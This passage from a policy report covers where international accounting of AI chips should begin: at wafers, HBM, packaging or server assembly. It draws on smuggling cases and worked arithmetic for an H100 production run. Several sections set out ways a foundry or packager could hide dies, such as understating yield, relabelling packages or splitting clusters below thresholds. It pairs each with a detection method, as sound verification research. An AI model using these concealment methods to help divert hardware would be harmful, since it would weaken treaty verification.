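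This stock could also grow without anyone breaking a rule. Chip companies often keep a "die bank", a stock of finished dies or uncut wafers that they package when orders arrive, and the silicon lasts for years in proper storage. Export controls can also leave companies with stock they can't sell, which Epoch AI has to allow for in its production estimates. The shortage currently keeps these stocks small, and TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in inventory. If demand fell, the stocks would grow even if TSMC kept checking.

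A state could then ship loose dies to an undeclared packager. The dies that Sophgo passed to Huawei took this route, and a packaging account that covered only plants run by TSMC and its partners would not have recorded them.

Cooperating designers could make loose dies less useful by building in a lock that keeps each die from starting until it receives a key at final test in an inspected plant. Stolen dies would then be useless without another break-in. The lock would have to withstand attack by a state, and such locks still need years of development. It would not affect dies that a state designed itself, because the state could leave the lock out.

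Some accelerators use ordinary packages. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, the accelerator with graphics memory described earlier, has a single logic die in its package, with the memory chips around the package on the circuit board. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, uses the same die design, so the packages are hard to tell apart until a board maker adds 96 GB of memory to one and 32 GB to the other. An account could include both, which would mean tracking gaming hardware, or start only when the boards are finished. Ignoring gaming cards altogether is risky because some customers have bought them in bulk to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms.

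Cerebras's wafer-scale processor has no HBM, so a rule that defined packaging as joining logic to HBM would leave it out. But Cerebras still has to connect the wafer to power and cooling and test it, so a rule based on the first full-speed test would cover it. That rule would also cover accelerators with graphics memory, though it would need a performance threshold to avoid covering every phone chip.

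### How hard is it to hide a packaging line?

A packaging line is much easier to hide than a leading-edge foundry. TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and bring it to full production. Packaging equipment takes seven to nine months to arrive, and Live in the Future estimates that a new packaging line needs 12 to 18 months to reach tens of thousands of wafers a month. TSMC plans to spend 70–80% of its 2026 capital budget on advanced processes, and 10–20% on packaging, testing, mask making and smaller items combined.

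A secret line could be far smaller than that. To package 10,000 large accelerators a year, twice as many as one of the sites that worried Scher and Thiergart, it would need about 1,000 interposer wafers, or 20 a week. At the capacity expected for the end of 2026, TSMC would process 1,000 wafers in about six hours. The wiring on an interposer is coarse enough for a foundry with older machines to make. Buyers looking for extra packaging capacity are turning to companies including UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that specialises in older processes. Memory makers and conventional packaging companies buy many of the same bonding and grinding machines, so a few extra orders might not stand out.

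The skill is harder to get than the machines. Large packages warp when they heat up, and one bad connection can ruin the whole component. Wei said in October that he didn't believe any other company could yet produce packages as large as TSMC's biggest. But a state could settle for smaller packages and accept losses that would bankrupt a commercial plant. If half its packages failed, 20,000 sets of dies and memory would still give it 10,000 accelerators.

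A secret packaging line would need a supply of dies and stacks, which are much harder to make in secret than the packages. So if full accountancy began at packaging, foundries would still have to at least report how many advanced dies they shipped, and to whom. Otherwise, inspectors would be unlikely to learn that a secret line had dies to package.

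## Starting at server assembly

An accelerator that has passed its final test still needs a board and a server before anyone can use it. Accounts that began at server assembly, the last of the four candidate stages, would count the machines that data centres buy. Inspectors would deal with complete computers instead of dies and memory stacks. But the hardware would be ready to run by the time anyone recorded it.

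### What the assembler would record

An assembler normally switches on each finished server to test it, and software can read the accelerators' identity codes during the test. The assembler would enter those codes in the accounts, along with the server's serial number, model, buyer and destination. Many servers hold eight accelerators, while one of Nvidia's GB300 racks holds 72 on 36 boards. An entry for a rack should list all 72 codes, because an inspector who counted only racks could fail to notice that half the boards in one were missing.

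From server assembly on, the sender and the receiver would both record each move, whether to a distributor, a warehouse or a data centre. Repairs need entries too. If a data centre with 1,000 eight-accelerator servers replaces 400 failed accelerators in a year, it should still have 8,000 in its servers. It should also be able to show the 400 failed accelerators, or a receipt from whoever took them back.

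Several plants may share the assembly work. Wistron's factory in Texas, for example, makes GB300 boards, and another company may build them into racks. Opening the entry at the board plant is safer, because the boards already carry the accelerators when they leave it.

Registration should begin when the server leaves the assembler. If it waited until the server reached a data centre, operators would declare what they had installed, and inspectors could check it in place. But a buyer who never meant to install the servers would have nothing to declare, and nobody would have a record of them between the factory and the data centre. Past smuggling cases suggest that this is the worst part of the chain to leave out.

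### Easy to count, ready to use

Servers are very easy to recognize. An inspector can open the case to see the accelerators and run a short test to confirm how fast they are. There are also far fewer servers than chips to count. A site with 5,000 H100s, the size that worried Scher and Thiergart, needs only 625 eight-accelerator servers.

Starting at server assembly avoids the worst disputes over trade secrets, because inspectors would not need to see a chip's layout or a foundry's yield. They would still learn who is buying how many servers, and cloud companies would rather keep that private, but any account that follows accelerators to their users would reveal the same information.

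Relevance is equally good. The same companies build ordinary servers, but nobody would confuse one with a machine that holds eight B300s.

A register based on performance would include machines that an HBM account misses, such as Cerebras's wafer-sized processors and servers with graphics-memory cards. But it could miss servers from small assemblers, because almost any computer firm can put a few cards into a server, whereas a foundry costs billions of dollars.

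Servers also do poorly on lasting identity because they can be taken apart. The number on a case stays the same even when someone replaces everything inside it, so the accounts have to track the accelerators by their codes.

The weakest point of starting at server assembly is that a server needs almost no further work before it can be used. Even with monthly inspections, a missing server could have been running elsewhere for weeks before the next inspection.

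The size of the machines may not make up for this. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. ChinaTechNews.com's *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) contrasts these remarks with his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He told senators he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips, and that in a "complicated and vast" supply chain "there are sources of leakages".

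### Where the smuggled hardware went missing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. No agency keeps a running account of the chips, and they are tracked only through sellers' records and occasional checks. The enforcement record therefore shows where hardware tends to disappear under that system, but not how well accountancy would work.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar median estimate of 466,000, with a 90% range of 211,000 to about 1.09 million. Many of the chips were faster than an H100, so Epoch AI puts their combined capacity at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total.

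Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. It first collected allegations of diversion from indictments and news investigations, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may not have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undiscovered cases, assuming that about a quarter of all diversion is discovered. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

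The other calculation started with the dealers who sell smuggled chips in China. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips. The two results are close, but both have very wide ranges, and the detection rate used in the first is largely a guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had found 80% of the diversion instead of 25%, the first estimate would fall by more than two-thirds.

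The individual cases are more useful for choosing a starting point. Two of them account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips, and in both the hardware apparently went missing after assembly.

The larger case involves Super Micro, an American server maker. US prosecutors allege that people at the company arranged to sell $2.5 billion of servers to another firm, which passed most of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 accelerators. A contractor has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges.

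These servers went from a known factory to a known buyer. The indictment alleges that the buyer had nowhere to store or use so many machines. An inspector with a list of its purchases could have discovered this in one visit.

The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing processors were diverted. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, but PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports an indictment, unsealed on 8 December, that accuses an electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers to China while working on Megaspeed's behalf.

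Huang told the senators that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. But *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) notes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Nvidia's blacklist did not bind those customers, but a shared register would have shown their deliveries. In his written testimony to the committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

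McGuire, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, thought the most important thing to learn from the hearings was how many chips had been diverted, but Huang did not give a number. McGuire wants investigators to work out how many chips went to which data centres, information that a server register would already have contained.

Many other losses were small. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study by the research group C4ADS, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 per shipment. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that would be about nine chips each.

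Customs records also show a gap further along the route. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs offices can disagree for innocent reasons, such as how they treat goods in transit. Still, the comparison is like matching a sender's records with a receiver's, and it revealed a $3.2 billion discrepancy without using serial numbers.

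### Checking where a server is

If registered servers can disappear after delivery, someone has to keep checking where they are. In 2026, Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five ways to do this: visiting the chips, having owners mail them in, inspecting them by video, using inventory software, and geolocation. They looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based verification, a form of geolocation, met all four criteria.

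In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it can't seem closer unless a device near the server has a copy of its secret key.

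The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. That is a strong result for export enforcement, but it applies only partly to a treaty, which might have to deal with a state that controls the local network and has the means to attack the keys. Pings also can't show that a server has moved to another building in the same city, so they can't replace a stocktake.

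*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines methods that could be ready in about a year. It suggests using timing checks for initial detection and following up anything odd by video or in person. In-person visits work well but take a lot of labour, and a dishonest owner could stage a video tour or generate one with AI. The study also proposes using export enforcement to test methods for future international agreements.

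The IAPS study finds that timing checks reveal little about chips during shipping and warehousing, since a chip has to be running and connected to reply. This matters a great deal for accountancy because large numbers of chips can be in transit or storage. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 accelerators were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling.

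A chip that doesn't reply may be in a box, broken, switched off or in the wrong country. With a register, inspectors would at least know which chips should reply and who last had them. An older IAPS study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, also recommended combining timing checks with a central registry. Inspectors could check a sample of the servers in storage and then seal the boxes, as the IAEA does with nuclear material between visits.

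### Loose accelerators, small assemblers and gaming cards

A server register leaves out every accelerator that never goes into a registered server. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) studied online listings in China and found that listings for servers offered an average of about 1,200 processors each, and listings for loose cards about 400. CNAS warns that these figures are patchy and probably unreliable, but there is evidently a market for loose cards.

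Such a card plugs into an ordinary server, so a small computer firm could start making AI servers in an afternoon. Inspectors can't visit every such firm. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, as parts of much larger contracts. An agreement might reasonably ignore 56 chips, but a state could buy through hundreds of small firms. That would be easier under a size threshold such as 16 H100-equivalents, because a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards counts as only about four.

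Data centres also have legitimate reasons to keep loose accelerators. If the operators of a million accelerators kept another 2% as spares, they would have 20,000 spares, enough for four of the 5,000-accelerator sites. The agreement could require test houses to register every accelerator they sell outside a server. That would close most of the gap, but the accounts for those accelerators would then start at packaging and final test.

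Gaming cards are harder to deal with. Workshops in China have rebuilt Nvidia's RTX 4090, moving the processor to a new board with a server-style cooler and 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount. Its successor, the RTX 5090, performs 8-bit arithmetic at a little less than half the speed of an H100. Sellers on Chinese social media advertised the 5090 alongside H100s and B200s, according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, which describes a Financial Times investigation.

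A gaming card leaves the factory as an ordinary consumer product, so the server assembler has nothing to register. The workshop that turns it into AI hardware is unlikely to register it voluntarily. The number of cards involved is also hard to estimate. The cases in Epoch AI's database that name a model all involve data-centre chips, so the estimate of 466,000 probably leaves out most gaming cards.

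### What an earlier start would have changed

Starting earlier would have helped with some of these losses but not with most of the hardware in the known cases:

| Hardware | Where it left the known chain | Would an earlier start have recorded it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dies that Sophgo passed to Huawei | Between the foundry and packaging | Yes, if accounting began at the foundry |
| Loose data-centre cards and spares | After final test, outside any registered server | Yes, if accounting began at packaging or earlier |
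| Servers in the Super Micro case | After assembly, through the first buyer | A server register would already include them |
| Accelerators missing from Megaspeed's sites | After import | A server register would already include them |
| Rebuilt gaming cards | After sale as consumer products | Only if the account included gaming cards |

Starting earlier would have made little difference on its own in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, because somebody would still have had to record each resale, visit the buyers and look for the servers. These two cases account for more than four-fifths of the chips in Epoch AI's list, so tracking after assembly is probably the first thing to get right, whatever the starting point.

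We can't conclude from Epoch AI's list that few losses occur upstream, because it covers only finished chips that smugglers moved into China. It excludes the Sophgo dies, which were lost before packaging and reportedly numbered in the millions. The 466,000 smuggled accelerators would contain only 932,000 logic dies even if each had two. Comparing die counts exaggerates the difference in computing power, since Huawei's dies are slower than Nvidia's, but the Sophgo loss was still large.

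An earlier start would also help inspectors check the assembler. If accounting began with the server, staff who wanted to divert 100 servers could just not register them. With accounts from the packaging plant, inspectors would know that the assembler had received 800 more accelerators than it had put into registered servers.

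## One production run counted from four starting points

The same hardware passes through all four candidate stages, so one production run is enough to compare them. Suppose a foundry makes 10,000 wafers of the die used in Nvidia's H100, and other plants turn the dies into accelerators and servers. The H100 is no longer new, but having only one logic die per package keeps the arithmetic simple.

### From wafers to servers

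Each wafer is 300 millimetres across and each die covers 814 square millimetres. A common formula estimates how many whole dies of area S fit on a wafer of diameter d:

dies per wafer = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of a die, which gives 86.8. That is too high because dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so many dies at the edge would be incomplete. The second term estimates how many to subtract by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. It comes to 23.4, which leaves 63 whole dies.

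De Vries (2005), in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, compared several such formulas with exact counts and derived coefficients that make them more accurate. A real wafer may hold slightly fewer dies than the formula gives. Epoch AI assumes the outer 3 millimetres are unusable, which would lower the result to 60. An inspector inside the foundry can count the dies on one wafer, so the formula is mainly useful for checking a declaration from outside.

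The remaining inputs are assumptions:

| Stage | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Die sites | 63 per wafer | 630,000 |
| Usable dies | 70% of sites | 441,000 |
| HBM stacks used | 5 per package | 2,205,000 |
| Accelerators | 95% of packages pass | 418,950 |
| Servers | 8 accelerators each | About 52,400 |

The stack total includes the memory in the 22,050 packages that fail.

These inputs are realistic for an H100. Nvidia's white paper on the chip gives the same die area and number of stacks, and lists server boards with four or eight accelerators. Epoch AI puts the share of usable dies at 50–85% for advanced processes, with lower figures for larger dies. For the mature type of CoWoS that the H100 uses, it estimates that 95–99% of packages pass.

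The run would equal about 2% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, an Epoch AI figure cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

### Five losses

Now suppose that one of five things goes wrong. The sizes are assumptions too.

- Someone diverts 200 wafers from the foundry. They hold 8,820 usable dies, which need 44,100 HBM stacks.
- The foundry declares that 68% of its dies are usable when the true figure is 70%, and keeps 12,600 good dies off the books.
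- A memory maker sends 44,100 stacks to an undeclared packaging plant.
- 4,000 finished accelerators disappear before they reach the server assembler.
- 500 servers, holding 4,000 accelerators, disappear after delivery.

All of these are large enough to matter. The 200 wafers would fit in eight standard carriers weighing about 60 kilograms in total, and a competent packager could turn them into 8,379 accelerators, enough for more than 1,000 servers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors check that "not many" advanced AI chips are in use at undeclared locations. Even 4,000 H100s would be 250 times a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

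The table assumes each account follows the hardware from its starting point to the data centre, and that inspectors have no records from earlier stages. "Inferred" means inspectors would notice a mismatch elsewhere and have to work out the cause.

| Loss | Start at logic wafers | Start at HBM | Start at packaging | Start at server assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 wafers diverted | Seen directly | Inferred if the diverter uses declared stacks | Invisible | Invisible |
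| Yield declared as 68% | Inferred from the scrap | Inferred if the diverter uses declared stacks | Invisible | Invisible |
| Stacks sent to an undeclared packager | Inferred if the packager uses declared dies | Seen directly | Invisible | Invisible |
| Accelerators lost before assembly | Seen directly | Seen directly | Seen directly | Invisible |
| Servers lost after delivery | Seen directly | Seen directly | Seen directly | Seen directly |

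The foundry recorded the 200 wafers when production began, so a later count comes up 200 short. If it had never recorded them, inspectors would need the machine logs or the deliveries of blank wafers to detect them. An account that began at packaging would open with 432,180 dies instead of 441,000, with no sign that any were missing.

An HBM account has no record of the dies, but the diverter can't use them without 44,100 stacks. If those come from a declared memory maker, inspectors will find them missing and can ask why someone wanted them. Similarly, a foundry account has no record of diverted stacks, but inspectors will find dies missing if the diverter takes them from a declared foundry to use with the stacks. Both inferences fail if the diverter has another source for the second component.

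Accelerators can be stolen between final test and server assembly even if every plant is honest. Koopmanschap and Barten note that stealing enough chips in transit gets easier as the number needed for a violation falls. If 4,000 were stolen, any account that started at or before packaging would show the loss, because the assembler would record receiving 4,000 fewer than the packager shipped.

All four accounts contain the 500 missing servers, but someone still has to visit the data centre and count.

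### Two percentage points of yield

The false yield is the hardest of the five losses to find at the foundry because the declared total is correct. The foundry declares 428,400 good dies and 201,600 rejects, when the true numbers are 441,000 and 189,000. Both pairs add up to 630,000.

Understating yield is also a better way to steal dies than taking wafers. The 200 wafers are 2% of the run and have 12,600 die sites, but 30% of those dies don't work. Understating yield by two percentage points frees 12,600 working dies without any wafer leaving the building.

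Checking whether the declared yield is plausible would not help much, because across Epoch AI's range of 50–85%, the same 10,000 wafers could produce between 315,000 and 535,500 usable dies. Yields also change over time. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues point out in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that SMIC, China's leading foundry, could make many more AI dies from the same share of its capacity if its yield improved slightly. To hide dies, a dishonest foundry might therefore only have to keep reporting last year's yield after its process improved.

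Inspectors have a better chance if they count the scrap. If the foundry has recorded 12,600 good dies as rejects and diverted them, its scrap bins contain 189,000 dies instead of the 201,600 in its books. The foundry could fill the gap with dead dies from an older run, so inspectors would need to read some of the die codes. It could also claim to have already destroyed the missing dies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that governments buy broken AI chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction. Extending this to rejected dies would give the foundry a reason to hand them over, though dead dies are worth very little.

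Inspectors could also watch the wafer test. A random sample of 100 wafers contains 6,300 dies. If dies failed independently, the sample's yield would usually be within about 1.2 percentage points of the true yield, so inspectors would probably detect a foundry misstating its yield by two points. In practice, defects cluster and some wafers are much worse than others, so the sample would have to be larger. Inspectors would also have to check the test program, since the foundry could set it to fail good dies.

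### Comparing dies with memory

Suppose the foundry sends the 12,600 hidden dies to the usual packaging plant, and the plant is part of the scheme. The plant packages all 441,000 dies but declares only the accelerators made from the 428,400 recorded dies.

In the account of dies, 428,400 dies go in and 406,980 good accelerators come out. This is a pass rate of 95%, which shows no sign of a problem.

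The memory account shows 2,205,000 stacks used, enough for 441,000 packages, and the same 406,980 accelerators. The plant can say that the other packages failed. That implies a pass rate of 92.3%, which is a bit low but believable unless an inspector asks to see the failed packages.

Both stories can't be true, because the plant could not have assembled 441,000 packages from 428,400 dies. An inspector with both accounts can calculate the difference:

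undeclared dies = stacks used ÷ stacks per package − declared dies

With these numbers, the result is 2,205,000 ÷ 5 − 428,400 = 12,600. If the hidden dies had come from the 200 diverted wafers instead, the declared total would be 432,180 and the result would be 8,820.

A considerable advantage of this calculation is that it does not use the foundry's yield. Inspectors need only the number of good dies the foundry says it shipped, which they can check against the memory makers' records. To get around this check, the foundry would have to involve the memory makers, which are separate companies and often in another country, or find stacks that the account does not cover. The hidden dies would need only 63,000 HBM stacks, and Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that the Chinese memory company CXMT would make about 2 million in 2026.

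The comparison would also help detect false packages. According to Patel and colleagues, some HBM entered China attached to non-functional chips after the US controls of December 2024. An account of memory alone might list these as ordinary packages, but the foundries' records would show no matching AI dies.

Timing is a more ordinary problem. If the run takes 13 weeks, the foundry finishes about 34,000 usable dies a week, so a one-week error in when the dies reach packaging creates a gap nearly three times as large as the theft. Epoch AI's methodology assumes that a logic die is finished 10 weeks before the accelerator is sold, with a range of 8 to 14, while Epoch AI's FAQ uses 12. Inspectors therefore have to count the dies and memory stacks in storage on the same date, or match the serial numbers in each package, rather than just compare one quarter's dies with the same quarter's memory.

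In a cruder comparison, Epoch AI's public estimates left 36% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2024, worth about $2.65 billion, unattributed to the four large American designers. The unexplained share fits reports of stockpiling in China before the US controls, and it fell to 15% in the next quarter. But it could also include purchases by other designers, stock held by suppliers or errors in the model, and Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones. An estimate based on company revenues might reveal a national stockpile, but it would almost certainly miss a theft like the one in the example, where the hidden dies would use only 2.9% of the run's memory.

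The dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC are a real case where outsiders could compare the two components. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes a CSIS report that put the number at more than 2 million. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies and that China had acquired 13 million HBM stacks. Huawei's main processors use about four stacks per die, so those stacks could supply about 3.25 million dies.

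The stack count therefore fits the higher estimate better. It doesn't settle the question, because SMIC was also making dies for Huawei, other Chinese companies use HBM, and some of the stacks were probably meant for later production. Still, an inspector who had heard only about the 2 million dies would have had good reason to look for more dies.

### Other yields, stacks and accelerators

Changing the yield alters the size of some losses but not the entries in the table. The 200 diverted wafers would hold 6,300 usable dies at a yield of 50% and 10,710 at 85%. Understating the yield by two points frees 12,600 dies at either yield, because the two points apply to every die site in the run. It therefore always provides more working dies than diverting 2% of the wafers.

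The number of stacks per package matters more, at least for comparing dies with memory. Inspectors need to know the number, whether it is five or eight. If they divided the 2,205,000 stacks by six instead of five, they would expect 367,500 dies, fewer than the foundry declared, and would not notice that any were missing.

That mistake is quite possible, because the H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100 but has six stacks. Nvidia reports sales of the two together, so Epoch AI had to model the mix when it estimated how much memory bandwidth had shipped. A packaging plant could account for all the stacks that went to the hidden dies by declaring 63,000 H100s, about one in seven of its packages, as H200s. Inspectors could test a sample for this, since an H100 has 80 GB of memory and an H200 has 141 GB.

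Newer accelerators have two logic dies. For Nvidia's B200, Epoch AI estimates a die area of about 800 square millimetres and a die yield of 40–70%, with 60% as the most likely figure. The table repeats the run with those numbers and eight stacks per package, keeping the assumption that 95% of packages pass:

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Die sites per wafer | 63 | 64 |
| Usable dies | 441,000 | 384,000 |
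| HBM stacks used | 2,205,000 | 1,536,000 |
| Accelerators | 418,950 | 182,400 |
| Accelerators from 200 diverted wafers | 8,379 | 3,648 |
| Accelerators from two points of hidden yield | 11,970 | 6,080 |

The losses look smaller for the B200, but each one does more than twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the amount of computing involved is similar. Nvidia's current Rubin accelerator would give roughly the same results if its yields are comparable. Nvidia describes it as two dies of the largest size a lithography machine can print, and SemiAnalysis counts eight stacks.

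The assumption of eight accelerators per server is already out of date for these products. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes the rack as the unit Nvidia now sells. At 72 accelerators per rack, the B200 run would fill about 2,530 racks, and 4,000 missing accelerators would fill 56 racks instead of 500 servers. This affects how many objects an inspector has to find, but not which accounts include them.

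Packaging yield could make a bigger difference. Epoch AI's range for the B200 is 65–95%, although TSMC's CoWoS lines have reportedly done better since. The run contains enough dies for 192,000 packages, so the two ends of that range differ by 57,600 accelerators. A plant still learning a new process could report many false failures without looking suspicious. Comparing die and memory counts would not expose them, because each false failure would account for two dies and eight memory stacks, as a real one would. Inspectors would have to see the packages reported as failed.

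## Writing the rule that says where counting begins

Inspectors can compare dies with memory only if somebody has recorded both, so an agreement has to state which objects must be recorded and when. The fullest attempt so far is Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025. Its monitoring starts with fabrication and covers HBM, logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly, without choosing among the four candidate stages. A technical body would then track each new AI chip until somebody installs it in a declared cluster.

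### MIRI's Article VI

MIRI wants to track new chips immediately and to prevent an unmonitored supply chain from developing alongside the monitored one. It considers this feasible because few plants are involved, and expects little disruption to other products because AI chips are easy to tell apart. Elsewhere in the same document, MIRI is less confident. It concedes in the notes on definitions that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and in the notes on precedents it calls production monitoring complicated because a chip's function is hard to judge from the outside.

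The draft leaves this problem to an unwritten annex, which would define AI chips, the plants that make them and the "relevant hardware", and would set out the monitoring methods. For now, Article II describes AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations" and adds that the term may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. This definition gives graphics processors as an example but contains no numbers, such as a minimum level of performance, so it could include almost any gaming card.

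Where tracking isn't feasible, or a plant hasn't introduced it, production must stop until the technical body is satisfied. Gaps in monitoring therefore cost the chipmaker money, which gives it a reason to help close them. Uranium mines are under no comparable pressure. MIRI also considered banning all new AI chips, but prefers monitoring because the chips could be very useful.

Host governments may find the power to halt production hard to accept. The United States and China are the initial members of the Executive Council that oversees the technical body, and each can veto the body's decisions. Under the draft, either country could apparently keep a Taiwanese plant closed by vetoing a finding that the plant's monitoring was good enough.

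At the other end of the chain, the draft requires any group of chips above a certain size to be in a declared, monitored facility. The limit is 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to one group if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together over a network. An owner could keep two eight-H100 servers undeclared, but adding a third in the same building would exceed the limit.

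MIRI chose a limit of 16 partly because of how long training would take. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to complete a training run of 10²² operations, the level above which the draft requires approval and monitoring. They would take two years to reach 10²⁴, above which it prohibits training. The limit is also high enough to spare hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. MIRI thinks clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, is unsure about 1,000, and expects that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Even so, it accepts that the limit might have to fall to eight.

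For most newer products, the memory limit is the stricter one:

| Accelerator | Most allowed by computing capacity | Most allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (80 GB) | 16 | 16 |
| H200 (141 GB) | 16 | 9 |
| B300 (288 GB) | 7 | 4 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (96 GB) | About 31 | 13 |

The production rules and the cluster rules are not fully consistent. Under Article VI, the technical body tracks every sale of an AI chip. But according to the notes to Article V, the draft does not register all loose chips, and governments need only make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. A state could spread 5,000 H100s over 313 sites without exceeding the limit at any of them. The draft forbids splitting up chips to evade the rules, but inspectors would struggle to prove a violation unless the accounts also traced chips to small buyers.

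### What other proposals would record first

Scher and Thiergart propose that the main plants in the supply chain register with a central body, and that companies document each transfer and period in storage. Inspectors would visit foundries, audit inventory, interview staff and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could begin in less than a year, but they have low confidence in this estimate, which assumes political will like that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They leave the details of production tracking, including when a component's record should open, to later work. They rely on US export controls to define an AI chip, and the government had already had to revise those controls.

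*Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes a unique identifier for each chip above a computing threshold. It doesn't specify the threshold or when the manufacturer would add the identifier. If the manufacturer added it at final test, dies could disappear before they had one. Inspectors could also estimate a foundry's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines. This estimate might expose a plant that declared only half its output, but it wouldn't reveal 200 missing wafers.

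In 2024, the research organisation Convergence Analysis evaluated a possible US registry in which vendors would register their high-end chips and later owners would report transfers. The registry would be easy to start because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market. But most other designers kept their chips and sold cloud access to them, so a registry that relied on the leading vendors could miss Google's own accelerators in its data centres. Covering transfers between two foreign companies would also require a drastic extension of US law, which allies would probably resent. A treaty would avoid the legal problem because its members would accept the reporting duty themselves.

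*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would track the most advanced AI chips from fabrication to destruction. At a minimum, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would report. This minimum list leaves out AMD, all the memory makers and the outside packaging companies. The last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip, which is useful because it gives every seller a reason to get a receipt.

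The same proposal relies on random audits, which can work well for large losses. In the H100 example, 4,000 of 418,950 accelerators disappeared. An auditor who asked to see 500 accelerators, picked at random by serial number, would have about a 99% chance of picking at least one that was missing. But the auditor needs a complete list of serial numbers, because an accelerator that nobody registered can't be picked.

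*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a two-tier design. Chip plants would report their production volumes, and each finished high-performance chip would have its own record of ownership and location. The paper suggests deciding which chips qualify with standard benchmarks such as MLPerf, which measures how fast hardware runs AI workloads. A benchmark needs a working accelerator, so it can't classify a bare die. Each chip's record would begin at "the point of manufacture", but an accelerator with dies from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and packaging in Malaysia has several such points.

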